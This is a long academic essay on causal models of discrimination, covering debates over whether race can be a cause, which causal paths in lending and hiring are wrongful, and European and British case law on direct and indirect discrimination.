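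The 2024 paper is also more moderate than Kohler-Hausmann's original claim that the causal model is wrong. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann now write that testing for discrimination is neither impossible nor misguided, and they include the résumé experiment among the studies that reveal it. They ask researchers to state and defend their assumptions about what race is and what counts as fair treatment.

### Components and signals

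Maya Sen and Omar Wasow proposed in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", a collection of components that researchers can change one at a time instead of changing race as a whole. In the résumé experiment, researchers change one component, the name.

Weinberger objects that the proposal does not explain why only some changes of name are relevant. If a name is one part of race, replacing one white-sounding name with another also changes that part, but it would not test for racial discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose names because they indicated race, and a part of something does not necessarily carry information about the whole.

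Sen and Wasow also give no rule for which traits belong in the bundle. This is a problem if the bundle includes zip code. Changing zip codes alone shows how the bank treats addresses, but not how much racial disadvantage results, because that also depends on how segregated the city is.

Weinberger proposes treating names as signals of race. He accepts that race is socially constructed but denies that it must therefore consist of the signs by which people recognize it. He compares race with the authenticity of a painting. Buyers pay far more for an original than for a forgery that looks almost identical, and the value they place on authenticity is a social creation. A researcher could test authenticity's effect on price by telling buyers that a genuine painting is a forgery, which would change the painting's description but not its authenticity.

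A signal manipulation works in the same way. The researcher gives the résumé the sort of name the applicant would probably have had if she were of another race. If race can influence the employer only through the name, changing the name measures the effect of race along the path race → name → callback. The researchers were therefore right to leave out Maurice and Jerome, which employers might not have recognized as signals of race.

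The idea also applies when nobody changes the signal directly. In 2006, Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway compared the drivers police stopped by day with those they stopped at night, assuming that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. Darkness blocks the signal without changing anyone's race or appearance.

Kohler-Hausmann imagines a society where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. She argues that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss the hierarchy behind the custom. Weinberger replies that putting a cape on a commoner would be a good test of whether people on that pavement defer to Royals, even though it would not explain why Royals have privileges. His reply is convincing, because an experiment can detect unequal treatment without explaining where it comes from or why it is wrong.

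Signals are harder to isolate when people meet in person. After the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016, academics restaged it with a male actor as Clinton and a female actor as Trump, who copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many spectators disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. They interpreted the same smile differently when it came from a man. Changing the gestures to suit each actor's sex would not solve the problem, because almost any behaviour can seem masculine or feminine. Weinberger concedes that the effect of race or gender has no clear meaning when the list of signals is open-ended.

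Loan applications are closer to résumés than to debates, especially when an algorithm makes the decision from a fixed list of inputs. But it is still unclear whether a zip code is a signal of race. Changing the zip code on an application tests for an effect of race if loan officers treat it as a sign that the applicant is Black, but not if they use it to estimate flood risk. Weinberger regards redlining as more complicated than the cases his account covers.

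Mossé and colleagues argue that Weinberger's solution only works if schools, housing conditions and social class are all signals of race, not parts of it. That leaves only appearance and ancestry to make up race, so in their view Weinberger rejects the thick view rather than reconciling it with causal models. This is a fair description, but rejecting that view is a weakness only if it is correct. A common worry about the thick view is that people could change their race by moving house or choosing a different university. Mossé and colleagues answer that a trait can be part of race even if changing that trait alone would not change anyone's race.

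### Race as a higher-level description

Mossé and colleagues accept the thick view for the sake of argument but reject the conclusion. They point out that the conclusion also assumes that race and its components must appear in the same causal model.

They explain their alternative with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson object, one can say it pecked because the object was crimson or because the object was red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without changing its shade, so a single model with separate variables for colour and shade would violate modularity. Using two models avoids the problem, with one describing the effects of particular shades and the other the effects of red and blue.

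A rule called an alignment maps crimson and scarlet in the detailed model to red in the simpler one, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The alignment is causally consistent if changing the shade in the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same answer as making the corresponding change in the simpler model. It is consistent for this bird because every red shade has the same effect, so the simpler model is an abstraction of the detailed one.

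In the same way, race can be an abstraction of names, ancestry, schooling and housing. Changing the name on a résumé from Greg to Jamal is one way of changing race, just as changing crimson to cyan is one way of changing red to blue. The experiment measures the effect of race if other ways of changing it would have similar effects. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge that they might not. For example, replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university, might affect callbacks differently.

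The loan bank fails the test. Suppose race consists of the race recorded on the application form and the applicant's zip code. There are four ways to change an applicant's race from Black to white:

| Zip code before | Zip code after | Change in chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Redlined | Redlined | +15 points |
| Redlined | Other | +25 points |
| Other | Other | +5 points |
| Other | Redlined | −5 points |

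The average effect is 15 points if the zip codes before and after the change are distributed as they are among the bank's Black and white applicants. But the effects of the four individual changes vary widely, and one is negative. Race at this bank therefore differs from red in the bird example, and "the effect of race" has no single value until someone decides how to weight the changes.

Mossé and colleagues consider it an open and largely empirical question whether race has consistent enough effects across different settings to count as a cause. Their framework is a good answer to the claim that social construction makes causal models impossible, but it does not guarantee that a useful model exists in any particular case.

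They also distinguish two questions that the earlier debate had treated as one. The first is whether an applicant would have got the loan if she had been white. The second is whether she would have got it if being Black had a different social meaning, for example if it had nothing to do with living in a segregated neighbourhood. Critics of causal models often seem more interested in the second question, but it is also about cause and effect. Researchers can't answer it from a lender's files, because the files all come from the same society. They can get closer to an answer by comparing cities with and without HOLC maps, to see what happened when an institution treated neighbourhoods differently.

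### Which traits should change with race

The test in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel* changes race and keeps everything else the same. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023) discusses the criticism that the test therefore treats race as skin colour alone. In the most recent reply, *Which Effect of Race?*, Leavitt (2026) argues that an effect of race does not have to keep everything else the same, though many participants on both sides of the debate assume that it does.

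Leavitt imagines a decision-maker who could receive either of two files, one for a Black person and one for a white person. The researcher chooses which other traits the files share. Let y(r, v) be the average decision on a file with race r and other traits v. The all-else-equal effect gives both files the same traits, with weights ρ(v). It is the sum, over all values of v, of

[y(white, v) − y(Black, v)] × ρ(v).

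The within-race effect gives each file the traits found in its own group, with weights q(v | white) and q(v | Black). It is the sum of

y(white, v) × q(v | white) − y(Black, v) × q(v | Black).

A mixed effect holds some traits fixed and lets others vary with race. If the loan bank has equal numbers of Black and white applicants, the results are:

| Traits that change with race | Effect of race on approval |
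|---|---|
| None | 9 points |
| Zip code | 15 points |
| Zip code and income | 23 points |

One experiment can estimate all three effects. If the researcher assigns files to officers at random, differences between the officers will not distort the comparison. The files only need to include every relevant combination of race, zip code and income, and the researcher can then weight the results to estimate each effect. Many researchers also make race unrelated to the other traits in the files, and describe this as removing confounding. Leavitt argues that this second step only selects the all-else-equal effect as the one to estimate, and does nothing to avoid bias.

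A finding about the effect of ethnicity can change depending on whether associated traits are held equal or vary with it. Leavitt reanalysed a 2024 experiment on Spanish-language campaigning to see whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates, and detected no preference with everything else equal but did detect one when the associated traits varied with ethnicity.

The within-race effect alone is a weak basis for an accusation of discrimination. At the loan bank, it equals the raw gap of 23 points. Even a bank that considered only income would show one, because typical Black and white files contain different incomes. Leavitt does not favour any one effect for every purpose. Research on unequal health care, for example, often holds patients' medical needs fixed but lets their social class vary with race, on the principle that only needs and preferences justify different care.

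Mixed effects are the most useful of the three for redlining. The researcher holds acceptable traits such as income fixed and lets redlining attributes such as zip code vary with race. At the loan bank, this gives 15 points, which equals the joint effect of the direct arrow and the zip code path on Zhang and colleagues' graph. An auditor can measure this disadvantage without deciding whether race causes a person's zip code or partly consists of it, but would have to decide that to divide the 15 points into direct and indirect parts.

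In the résumé experiment, researchers have less control over which traits change, because each employer decides what a name suggests. If "Jamal" also makes an employer think of a poorer background, Leavitt counts that impression as part of the effect of perceived race. A name may also not change the race an employer perceives. Suppose the callback rate is 4 percentage points higher for résumés with white names, but the names change the perceived race for only 80% of employers. The effect among those employers is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 points. This assumes that the names don't affect callbacks from the other 20%, which would be false if some of those employers noticed social class but not race.

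Leavitt's approach requires a way to classify people as Black or white that does not depend on the traits that vary. He uses actual or presumed descent, so a white applicant with a zip code typical of Black applicants is unusual but still white. A strict defender of the thick view could object that social position helps determine a person's race. This objection has little force against an audit of mortgage lending where the application form records race separately from address.

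## Which paths are wrongful

Even if race is separate enough from its effects to be its own node in a causal graph, and everyone agrees on the arrows, people can still disagree about which paths make a decision wrongful. Zhang and colleagues' standard of objective justification doesn't settle which ones do. Moral philosophers give several answers, and some consider the path through income wrongful, though computer scientists usually call it explainable.

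The table shows how six possible grounds for calling a path wrongful apply to three paths, the last of which explains the Berkeley figures. Few philosophers discuss these exact paths, so most entries are inferred from their principles.

| A path is wrongful if it... | race → income → loan | race → zip code → loan | sex → department → admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| relies on something irrelevant to the decision | Allowed | Condemned, unless zip code helps to predict repayment | Allowed |
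| penalizes people for what they did not choose | Mostly condemned | Condemned where segregation limited people's choices | Allowed if women chose freely |
| compounds an earlier injustice | Condemned where discrimination lowered incomes | Condemned where discrimination decided who lives where | Doubtful |
| demeans or subordinates people | Depends on what they lose | Condemned if the bank writes off Black neighbourhoods | Depends on what they lose |
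| shows disrespect for a person | Allowed | Condemned if the bank ignores her own record | Allowed |
| reproduces inequality between groups | Condemned, unless the extra loans would do harm | Condemned, with the same exception | Condemned |

### Relevance and choice

The most familiar reason to call a path wrongful is that it runs through an attribute irrelevant to the decision. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) cites a version of this view from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that a fair procedure selects people on grounds rationally related to the purpose of the positions. Hiring someone because he is the manager's nephew fails this test, but refusing a loan because of low income passes, since income affects repayment.

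Relevance can't be the whole explanation, because race itself can be relevant. If discrimination has lowered Black borrowers' incomes and a bank cannot observe income, race will help predict repayment, and a bank that used it would pass the relevance test. Using an irrelevant attribute is not always wrongful either. Weinberger reports an argument by Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman that an arbitrary decision is not a moral problem by itself, but becomes one when the same people lose out in many places. For example, it would merely be foolish for one employer to hire by handwriting, but if every employer used the same handwriting software, people with untidy writing could not find work.

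A defender of the Berkeley departments could instead appeal to choice, because the women decided where to apply. Eidelson expects many people to agree that an action is worse if it burdens people who are already badly off through no fault of their own. By this standard, much of the income path is suspect, since nobody chooses their parents' wealth or an employer's prejudice. But a white applicant kept poor by illness has the same complaint, and Eidelson objects that this kind of concern has no clear connection to race or sex. It is also hard to say when a choice is free. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, suggests that injustice may steer women into lower-paid fields, and that fields may pay less because they attract women.

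### Earlier injustice

Hellman's main argument is that everyone has a moral reason not to compound an earlier injustice. A person compounds an injustice if she takes it, or its direct effects, as her reason for acting and thereby worsens the harm to the victim. One of Hellman's examples is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner abused her. Abused women are more likely to die while the policy runs, so the insurer's prediction is accurate, but the higher price adds a financial harm to the abuse.

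An action can worsen the effects of an injustice without compounding the injustice. Eidelson recounts Hellman's example of an entrepreneur who opens a business near a competitor that is struggling after a robbery. The new business makes the effects of the robbery worse, but the entrepreneur compounds the injustice only if the robbery or the competitor's resulting difficulties are the reason for opening.

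In Hellman's loan example, employers have turned down a man called Darnell because he is Black, so he earns less than he otherwise would. A lender that refuses him because of his low salary compounds the discrimination, even though salary is relevant and the lender has never considered race. The lender in the example then replaces salary with credit history, health and marital status, but this may not help. Low pay can damage a man's credit record and his chances of marrying, and the stress of discrimination can damage his health.

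Hellman distinguishes this case from data errors caused by injustice, such as a sexist manager's low ratings of good employees. Better measurement would correct the ratings but not change Darnell's salary. Plečko and Bareinboim's business-necessity test does not address his case either, because once a court accepts income as necessary, predictions may reproduce its real effect in full.

The principle is hard to turn into a list of forbidden attributes because it gives the lender a reason to weigh against others rather than a ban. Hellman accepts that it may help only applicants who narrowly miss the cut-off. It also applies only to the part of a path that comes from injustice. If employers' discrimination accounts for half of the income difference between the loan bank's Black and white applicants and the rest has innocent causes, Hellman's objection covers 4 of the income path's 8 points.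 The arrow from race to income does not show this split, and lenders rarely know it. Hellman answers that a lender should act on the best evidence available, and that the principle gives a weaker reason where injustice is a less likely cause.

The department path is a doubtful case of wrongful discrimination, even if injustice steered women into crowded fields. A committee that compares applicants within one department does not hold their choice of field against them, so it is more like the entrepreneur than the insurer. The university's decision about how many places to fund in each field would be a better target for criticism.

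Eidelson doubts that compounding an injustice is a distinct wrong. The victims in Hellman's examples are all badly off already, which is a reason not to burden them further, whatever caused their disadvantage. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, also argues that some of the principle's appeal comes from a different duty. Eidelson suggests that any remaining unease is about what the decision expresses, since someone who uses an injustice can seem comfortable with it. He imagines a wealthy recent immigrant from Africa, who has suffered little racial injustice, losing an opportunity because of a generalization about Black candidates. The decision doesn't add to an earlier wrong against her, but Eidelson finds it equally troubling.

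One way to test Hellman's principle is to compare Darnell with an applicant who earns just as little because of an illness. If the lender has as much reason to help the second man, the injustice behind Darnell's low income gives the lender no extra reason to help him. Hellman leaves open whether people should also avoid compounding misfortune. The immigrant's case is weaker evidence against the principle, because it shows only that a decision can be wrong without compounding an injustice, which does not undermine the objection to the income path.

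### Meaning, respect and patterns

Hellman also thinks that decisions can be wrong because they demean people, and that explicit classification by race or sex is more likely to do this than a neutral rule. On her view, the direct arrow usually both demeans people and compounds injustice, while the income path often compounds injustice without demeaning anyone. The use of zip codes could be demeaning or not, depending on how a bank uses them. A bank that refuses to lend anywhere in a Black neighbourhood marks its residents as inferior more plainly than a bank whose formula gives zip code a small weight among hundreds of variables.

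Moreau (2020), in *Faces of Inequality*, holds that discrimination can wrong people by subordinating them, by denying them the freedom to make choices without treating their race or sex as a drawback, or by depriving them of a good they need to be, and be seen as, the equals of others. If owning a home is such a good, a lending rule that excludes most Black families could be wrongful even when every refusal depends on income. The same rule for a store card might be acceptable, although the causal graph would be identical.

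In earlier work, Eidelson argued that many discriminatory acts are wrong because they fail to respect the equality or autonomy of the people they disfavour. On this view, a lender who rejects everyone from one district without reading their files probably shows disrespect, but a lender who studies each applicant's finances and takes their interests seriously does not, even if that lender refuses more Black applicants. Of the six grounds, this one comes closest to the usual classification in computer science, but it depends on the decision-maker's attitudes, which do not appear on the graph.

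In the 2021 article, Eidelson justifies anti-discrimination law as a whole on a different ground, that inequality does extra damage when it follows race or sex. If race predicts skill, employers will use race to guess at skill. Black workers then have less reason to acquire skills that employers will not notice, which confirms the guess. Segregation concentrates the resulting disadvantage, and stigma makes other people more willing to accept it. Both accurate and biased decisions can sustain this pattern, so all three paths are open to objection. This justification doesn't depend on how the pattern arose, because the damage would be the same if its origins were innocent.

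This justification depends on consequences. Eidelson imagines a bank that relaxes its criteria to lend to more Black applicants, many of whom then default and lose their homes. If the relaxed criteria would widen racial inequality overall, the bank should keep the original ones. The income path could therefore be wrongful when defaults are rare and acceptable when they are common.

In *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, Lippert-Rasmussen objects to judging disadvantages one at a time. He argues that missing out on a particular benefit is not unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just, and that group averages ignore how harms and benefits fall on individuals within a group. On this view, the causal paths to a single loan decision are not enough to tell whether the result is unjust. This is a good objection to treating every indirect effect as an injustice,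 but it is a weaker defense for lenders in a society where the overall distribution is unjust.

### Who counts as equally qualified

Economists face the same choice when they measure discrimination. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2022) defines total discrimination as a difference in treatment between equally qualified members of two groups, where the researcher has to decide what "equally qualified" means. Direct discrimination, in the paper's sense, is a difference in treatment between people who look identical to the decision-maker apart from their group. Systemic discrimination is the difference in treatment that arises because decisions elsewhere have given equally qualified people different records.

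The table applies these definitions to the loan bank. The direct column gives the average gain for Black applicants if the bank evaluated them with the formula it uses for white applicants.

| What makes two applicants equally qualified | Total | Direct | Systemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same zip code and income | 11 points | 11 points | 0 |
| The same income | 15 points | 11 points | 4 points |
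| Nothing, so that everyone counts as equally qualified | 23 points | 11 points | 12 points |

Choosing a qualification is much like choosing which paths to condemn. A researcher who requires only that people have the same income treats the path through zip code as discriminatory and the path through income as acceptable. Bohren and colleagues also let the researcher decide whether to count choices shaped by upbringing, such as taking a job with flexible hours. The dispute over women's choice of department is about the same question.

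Their experiment shows how much can depend on this choice. Real hiring managers rated three sets of résumés for entry-level jobs:

- Set A had white-sounding names and the work experience typical of white applicants.
- Set B had Black-sounding names and the same experience as set A.
- Set C had Black-sounding names and the experience Black applicants would have after employers had discriminated against them, at rates taken from an earlier study.

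Managers rated set C about a fifth of a standard deviation below set A. The difference between A and B was small and not statistically significant, so experience accounted for almost all of the gap. An ordinary résumé experiment, which compares only A and B, would have found little discrimination. The published version, *Systemic Discrimination* (2025), adds field evidence that discrimination can build up over several rounds of hiring, because employers discriminate more against inexperienced workers and later reward experience highly.

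These results show that an earlier wrong affects later decisions, but not that the later employers act wrongly. Hellman would say those employers have a reason to give the missing experience less weight. Someone who cares only about relevance could reply that experienced workers do the job better.

### Jamal and the three Gregs

Lily Hu, writing in Phenomenal World in 2019, argues that causal facts cannot tell us which comparison is fair. Jamal is a Black pupil at a predominantly Black high school, with a grade average of 3.7. To find out whether an employer has treated him fairly, a path-specific method compares him with the white pupil he would have been, whom Hu calls Greg. She describes three candidates:

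| White counterpart | School | Grade average | Source of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg | Jamal's school | 3.7 | None |
| Greg1 | Jamal's school | 3.9 | Gap between Black and white pupils at that school |
| Greg2 | A nearby, predominantly white school | 3.82 | Nationwide gap between Black and white pupils |

Hu thinks the facts give no reason to prefer one adjustment over another, because each uses a real gap. In her view, people first judge that an outcome is wrongfully biased and then draw the diagram to fit. Their choice of paths seems right only because the result matches what they already thought, and they change the paths when it doesn't. Hu therefore asks what causal reasoning adds.

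The three Gregs correspond to different paths. The original Greg differs from Jamal only along the direct arrow from race to the employer's decision. Greg1 also reflects a path from race to grades within the same school. Greg2 adds a path through the choice of school, but his grades come from a national average. If the graph includes schools, his grades should be those Jamal would have earned as a white pupil at the other school, and the national gap would give that result only by coincidence. Facts can therefore count against Greg2, but they can't settle the choice between Greg and Greg1, which depends on whether the employer should make allowance for a school that is hostile to Black pupils.

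Hu's point about drawing the graph is harder to answer. In *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020), she observes that adding a mediator can shrink the direct effect even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose the loan bank's 11-point direct effect arises because officers underestimate how reliable Black applicants are. An analyst who adds "perceived reliability" to the graph makes the whole effect indirect. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, it then counts as explainable unless someone lists perceived reliability as a redlining attribute. The only reason to list it is a prior judgement that acting on such perceptions is discriminatory.

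Even so, outcomes alone are not enough to judge a bank. One bank might have a 23-point gap because it lends only according to income, and another because its officers dislike Black applicants. Most people would judge the two banks differently, and the banks would need different reforms. It is also not circular to revise a choice of paths after seeing the results. People often test moral principles against particular cases, and anyone who reclassifies a path for one bank has to accept the consequences for others.

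A graph can also reveal inconsistent judgements. Suppose someone believes that the loan bank may use income as it does now, that neither race nor zip code may affect its decisions, and that Black and white applicants should have the same approval rate. If the bank follows the first two rules, the approval rate for Black applicants is still 8 points lower, because fewer of them have high incomes. She has to give up equal approval rates, restrict the use of income, or accept a preference for Black applicants that would itself be a direct effect of race. Weinberger similarly argues that causal models help people test whether a decision violates norms they have already settled on, but do not replace moral argument.

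Hu's examples suggest that some questions do not need such a test. Stuyvesant, an elite public high school in New York, admitted fewer than ten Black pupils. Hu thinks that judgements about the purpose of such schools and the value of racial balance in them will settle whether this is acceptable. Those judgements may also settle whether to change the admissions system, but how to change it is partly a causal question, because free tutoring and a different entrance exam would remove different obstacles.

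### When two unfair paths cancel

Weinberger asks whether discrimination is linked to paths or to path-specific effects. The difference matters when influences offset each other. His standard example of opposing paths is birth control pills, which raise the risk of thrombosis through a chemical in the blood but lower it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor.

Suppose an employer marks women down because they are women and also rewards tidy handwriting, which has nothing to do with the job. Tidy handwriting is more common among women, at 75% compared with 25% of men. The chances of being hired are:

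| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy handwriting | 60% | 80% |
| Untidy handwriting | 20% | 40% |
| All applicants | 50% | 50% |

The direct path lowers women's scores by 20 points and the handwriting path raises them by 20 on average, so the total effect of sex is zero. But every woman takes the 20-point penalty, while women with untidy handwriting gain nothing to offset it. Men with untidy handwriting also get lower scores for a silly reason.

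Effects can also cancel along a single path. If one manager favours men by 20 points and another favours women by 20, and each handles half the applications, the average direct effect is zero. A woman whom the first manager rejected because of her sex still has a complaint, even though the second manager favours women.

Cancellation is more reassuring when it happens for each person. If a bank adds back the 30 points that a redlined zip code takes off credit scores, no applicant ends up with a different score, so it would be odd to condemn the bank because its causal graph contains two arrows that cancel.

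The answer to Weinberger's question depends on why the path is wrongful. If the wrong is disrespect, a sexist manager wrongs a woman even when she would have failed the interview anyway, so the path can matter even if it doesn't affect the decision. If the wrong is compounding an injustice, the victim must suffer some further harm. Eidelson's concern about inequality between groups is mainly about totals, so the employer who hires half of each sex gives little cause for it.

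The choice also affects how much the baseline matters. At the loan bank, the size of the effect through zip code depends on the baseline, but the path exists under either one, so someone who objects to any use of zip codes doesn't need to choose a baseline. However, looking only at whether a path exists treats a trivial influence and a large one alike.

### Who should choose

Zhang and colleagues let the user list the redlining attributes, which is a problem if the user is the bank, because it could leave the list empty. Chockler and Halpern (2021) instead treat software as fair if a regulator would accept it. Roughly, the software is acceptable if changing the sensitive variables does not change the outcome when the allowed variables are held fixed.

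Moral as well as practical reasons favor giving the decision to a public body. Hellman notes that an insurer that stopped charging abused women more would risk losing customers to its competitors, so a law binding every insurer may be necessary. A regulator can also see whether many lenders exclude the same people, which no single bank's files would show. It could compare options using Plečko and Bareinboim's estimates of how much blocking each path reduces accuracy, although these do not show how much accuracy is worth giving up for a fairer decision.

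A regulator might also consider what the public accepts, but people's behaviour doesn't reliably show this. In Bohren and colleagues' experiment, hiring managers knew that discrimination had produced the differences in experience but still rated the affected résumés lower. They may have thought experience was a fair criterion, or failed to correct for the discrimination.

Another experiment supports the second explanation. The researchers randomly assigned workers to two groups and biased the performance scores upward for one and downward for the other. Evaluators who knew about the bias, and earned more for accurate predictions, still made no statistically significant adjustment for a worker's group. People's reliance on a biased record is therefore weak evidence that they approve of using it. Showing them the graph and asking about each path directly would be better. Hu has doubts about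 causal definitions of fairness, but accepts that drawing the diagram might help public debate.

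## European and British law: when a proxy counts as direct discrimination

European and British judges have for decades classified complaints as direct or indirect discrimination, and the classification often decides the case. An employer or lender can justify a rule that discriminates indirectly by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination has almost no such defence, as the barrister Kelly-Lyth explains in *Algorithmic discrimination* (2025). The main exception is for characteristics that a job genuinely requires, and the rules are also looser for age.

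Accurate predictions do not excuse direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues cite *Test-Achats* (2011), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (EU) ruled that insurers could not use sex to set premiums, even though sex helps predict claims. If an insurer uses occupation instead and women pay more as a result, it can offer the accuracy of its predictions as part of a justification.

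EU directives define direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably, on grounds of a protected characteristic, than another "is, has been or would be treated in a comparable situation". The words "would be" allow a court to compare the claimant with a hypothetical person, which is similar to counterfactual reasoning. Britain's Equality Act 2010 also distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination.

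Zhang and colleagues count only the arrow from the protected attribute to the decision in their graph as direct discrimination. In some of the leading cases, judges found direct discrimination even though there was no such arrow.

### Pregnancy and pension age

Elisabeth Dekker applied for a job as an instructor at a Dutch training centre and told the selection committee that she was pregnant. The committee thought she was the best candidate, but the centre turned her down because its insurer would not reimburse the cost of her maternity leave. In 1990 the Court of Justice ruled that this was direct sex discrimination, because pregnancy is a reason for refusal that can apply only to women. It made no difference that all the other candidates were women, or that hiring her would have cost the centre money.

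On a causal graph, the path is sex → pregnancy → hiring decision. If the centre would have hired a woman who was not pregnant, there is no direct arrow from sex to the decision. Zhang and colleagues would call the effect indirect discrimination if pregnancy were on the list of redlining attributes, and explainable if someone accepted the cost of maternity leave as a justification. An auditor could not estimate the natural direct effect from hiring records, because the formula requires the hiring rate for pregnant men and the records contain no such cases.

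In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*, also from 1990, the council let anyone of state pension age into its swimming pool for free. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, but the pension age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so she swam free and he paid 75 pence. By three votes to two, the House of Lords held that the council had directly discriminated against him. The majority asked whether he would have received the same treatment but for his sex, and treated the council's wish to help pensioners as irrelevant.

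Sex affected the price only through pension age, so there is again no arrow from sex to price. A path-specific audit could miss the discrimination. Suppose 4% of the men who use the pool are aged 60 to 64. Changing the men's sex along the path through pension age would raise the share of men who enter free by 4 percentage points, below Zhang and colleagues' usual threshold of 5.

British judges explain such cases by saying that the criterion "exactly corresponds" to the protected characteristic. As Weerts and colleagues describe the test, everyone disadvantaged by the criterion must have the characteristic, but the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has the characteristic. Pregnancy meets the test because everyone turned down for being pregnant is in the protected group, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. In the swimming pool case, the correspondence is exact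 only for people aged 60 to 64, because women under 60 also had to pay.

### Where judges refused to equate them

In 2014 Gareth Lee, a gay man, ordered a cake with the slogan "Support Gay Marriage" from Ashers, a bakery in Belfast. The owners refused to make it because of their Christian beliefs. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held unanimously that the refusal was not discrimination based on his sexual orientation. The owners objected to the message and would have refused any customer who wanted it. People of every sexual orientation support gay marriage, so the judges did not accept that such support was a proxy for being gay.

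Gay customers are probably more likely to want this slogan, which gives the path sexual orientation → message → refusal. The graph has the same shape as Dekker's, but the message is less closely tied to sexual orientation than pregnancy is to sex, since straight people can support gay marriage but men cannot become pregnant.

The Court of Justice does not always require an exact correspondence between the proxy and the protected characteristic. In *WABE* (2021), it held that a workplace ban on all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief was not direct discrimination, because everyone may have a religion or belief. A ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a large sign such as a headscarf. Weerts and colleagues point out that such a ban would also affect people who wear large political badges, so it would not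 count as direct discrimination under the British test.

The Court was less willing to find a link in *Jyske Finans* (2017). A Danish car-finance company had asked a Danish citizen born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity because his driving licence showed a birthplace outside Europe's free-trade area. The Court ruled that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, since a country can have several ethnic groups.

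### Electricity meters out of reach

The closest case to redlining is the Court of Justice's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). CHEZ, an electricity company, normally installed its customers' meters 1.7 metres above the ground. In Gizdova mahala, a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, it put them on pylons, six to seven metres up. It did this only in Roma districts, and said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, a non-Roma woman who ran a grocer's shop there, complained that she could not read her meter to check her bills.

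The Court of Justice ruled that the practice was direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the district's residents. Nikolova could complain even though she did not share that origin, because she suffered the same treatment on the same ground. The Bulgarian court had to establish CHEZ's reasons, but the judges listed evidence it could consider:

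- CHEZ used the high pylons only in districts known to be mainly Roma.
- In other cases, it had asserted that Roma people were responsible for most of the tampering.
- It had produced no evidence of the tampering, which it called common knowledge.
- It had treated every resident as a potential offender for many years.

If such facts raised a presumption of discrimination, CHEZ would have to prove that its reasons had nothing to do with ethnicity. This rule helps claimants who cannot see how a decision was made. *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* argues that it could help job applicants who lack detailed information about a recruitment algorithm.

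Even if ethnicity was found to have played no part, CHEZ would still have had to justify choosing districts by their record of tampering, because this apparently neutral criterion put Roma people at a particular disadvantage. The judges accepted the company's aims as legitimate but doubted that the practice was proportionate, because it stigmatized a whole district where most residents had done nothing wrong. There was also evidence that other electricity companies had found different ways to prevent tampering and moved their meters back down. Open Society Foundations' *Nikolova v CEZ Electricity* reports that CHEZ agreed to lower the meters before the Bulgarian court gave judgment.

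A causal graph of districts is more useful for this case than one of individual residents. The ethnic make-up of a district could affect the height of its meters directly or through the amount of recorded tampering, and the legal question was whether the direct arrow existed. A graph of individual residents would misrepresent the case. Changing Nikolova's ethnicity would not have changed the height of her meter, so her own ethnicity had no effect on how CHEZ treated her. A Roma neighbour's ethnicity may have affected where he lived, but it affected the height of his meter only through the district.

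By the same reasoning, a lender that avoids a zip code because most of its residents are Black discriminates directly against everyone who lives there, including white residents. If the lender avoids it because of floods instead, any discrimination is at most indirect.

### Danish housing areas

A more recent case concerned a Danish law that explicitly classifies neighbourhoods by their residents' origins. The law requires a reduction in public family housing in "transformation areas" (Court of Justice, *Prohibition of discrimination*, 2025). These areas have social problems such as unemployment and crime, and for five years more than half of their residents have been immigrants from "non-Western" countries or their descendants. Tenants in Slagelse and Copenhagen challenged the termination of their leases.

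The Advocate General, who advises the judges, had concluded in February 2025 that the law discriminated directly, according to The Brussels Times' *Forced integration of migrants in Denmark can be discrimination, European court rules* (2025). The Court of Justice left the Danish court to decide whether it did. It repeated that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough to determine ethnic origin. But it added that a criterion covering several ethnic groups can still be inseparable from ethnicity, and that documents from the drafting of a law can help show this.

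The judges told the Danish court to compare transformation areas with areas that had similar social problems but fewer immigrants. This resembles a controlled direct effect, with districts as the units. The comparison holds unemployment, crime and the other conditions fixed and varies only the share of "non-Western" residents. If tenants face a greater risk of losing their homes only where that share exceeds 50%, social problems cannot explain the difference.

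### When nobody knows why a group does worse

*Essop v Home Office* (2017) shows that a claim of indirect discrimination can require little causal knowledge. British civil servants had to pass a skills test to be promoted to certain grades. Nobody could explain why the pass rate for Black and minority ethnic candidates was about 40% of the rate for white candidates, or why candidates aged 35 or over did much worse than younger ones.

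The Court of Appeal held that the claimants had to show why their group was more likely to fail. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that they only had to prove that the test caused the group's disadvantage. The employer could still defeat an individual's claim by showing that he had failed for an unrelated reason, such as not turning up on time. Otherwise, it had to justify the test.

An auditor doing a path-specific analysis would have to know whether race affects test scores, through which variables, and whether race and test scores share a common cause. A claimant needs to show only that the test affects promotion and that pass rates differ by race. Indirect discrimination in law can therefore cover the effects that Zhang and Bareinboim call spurious.

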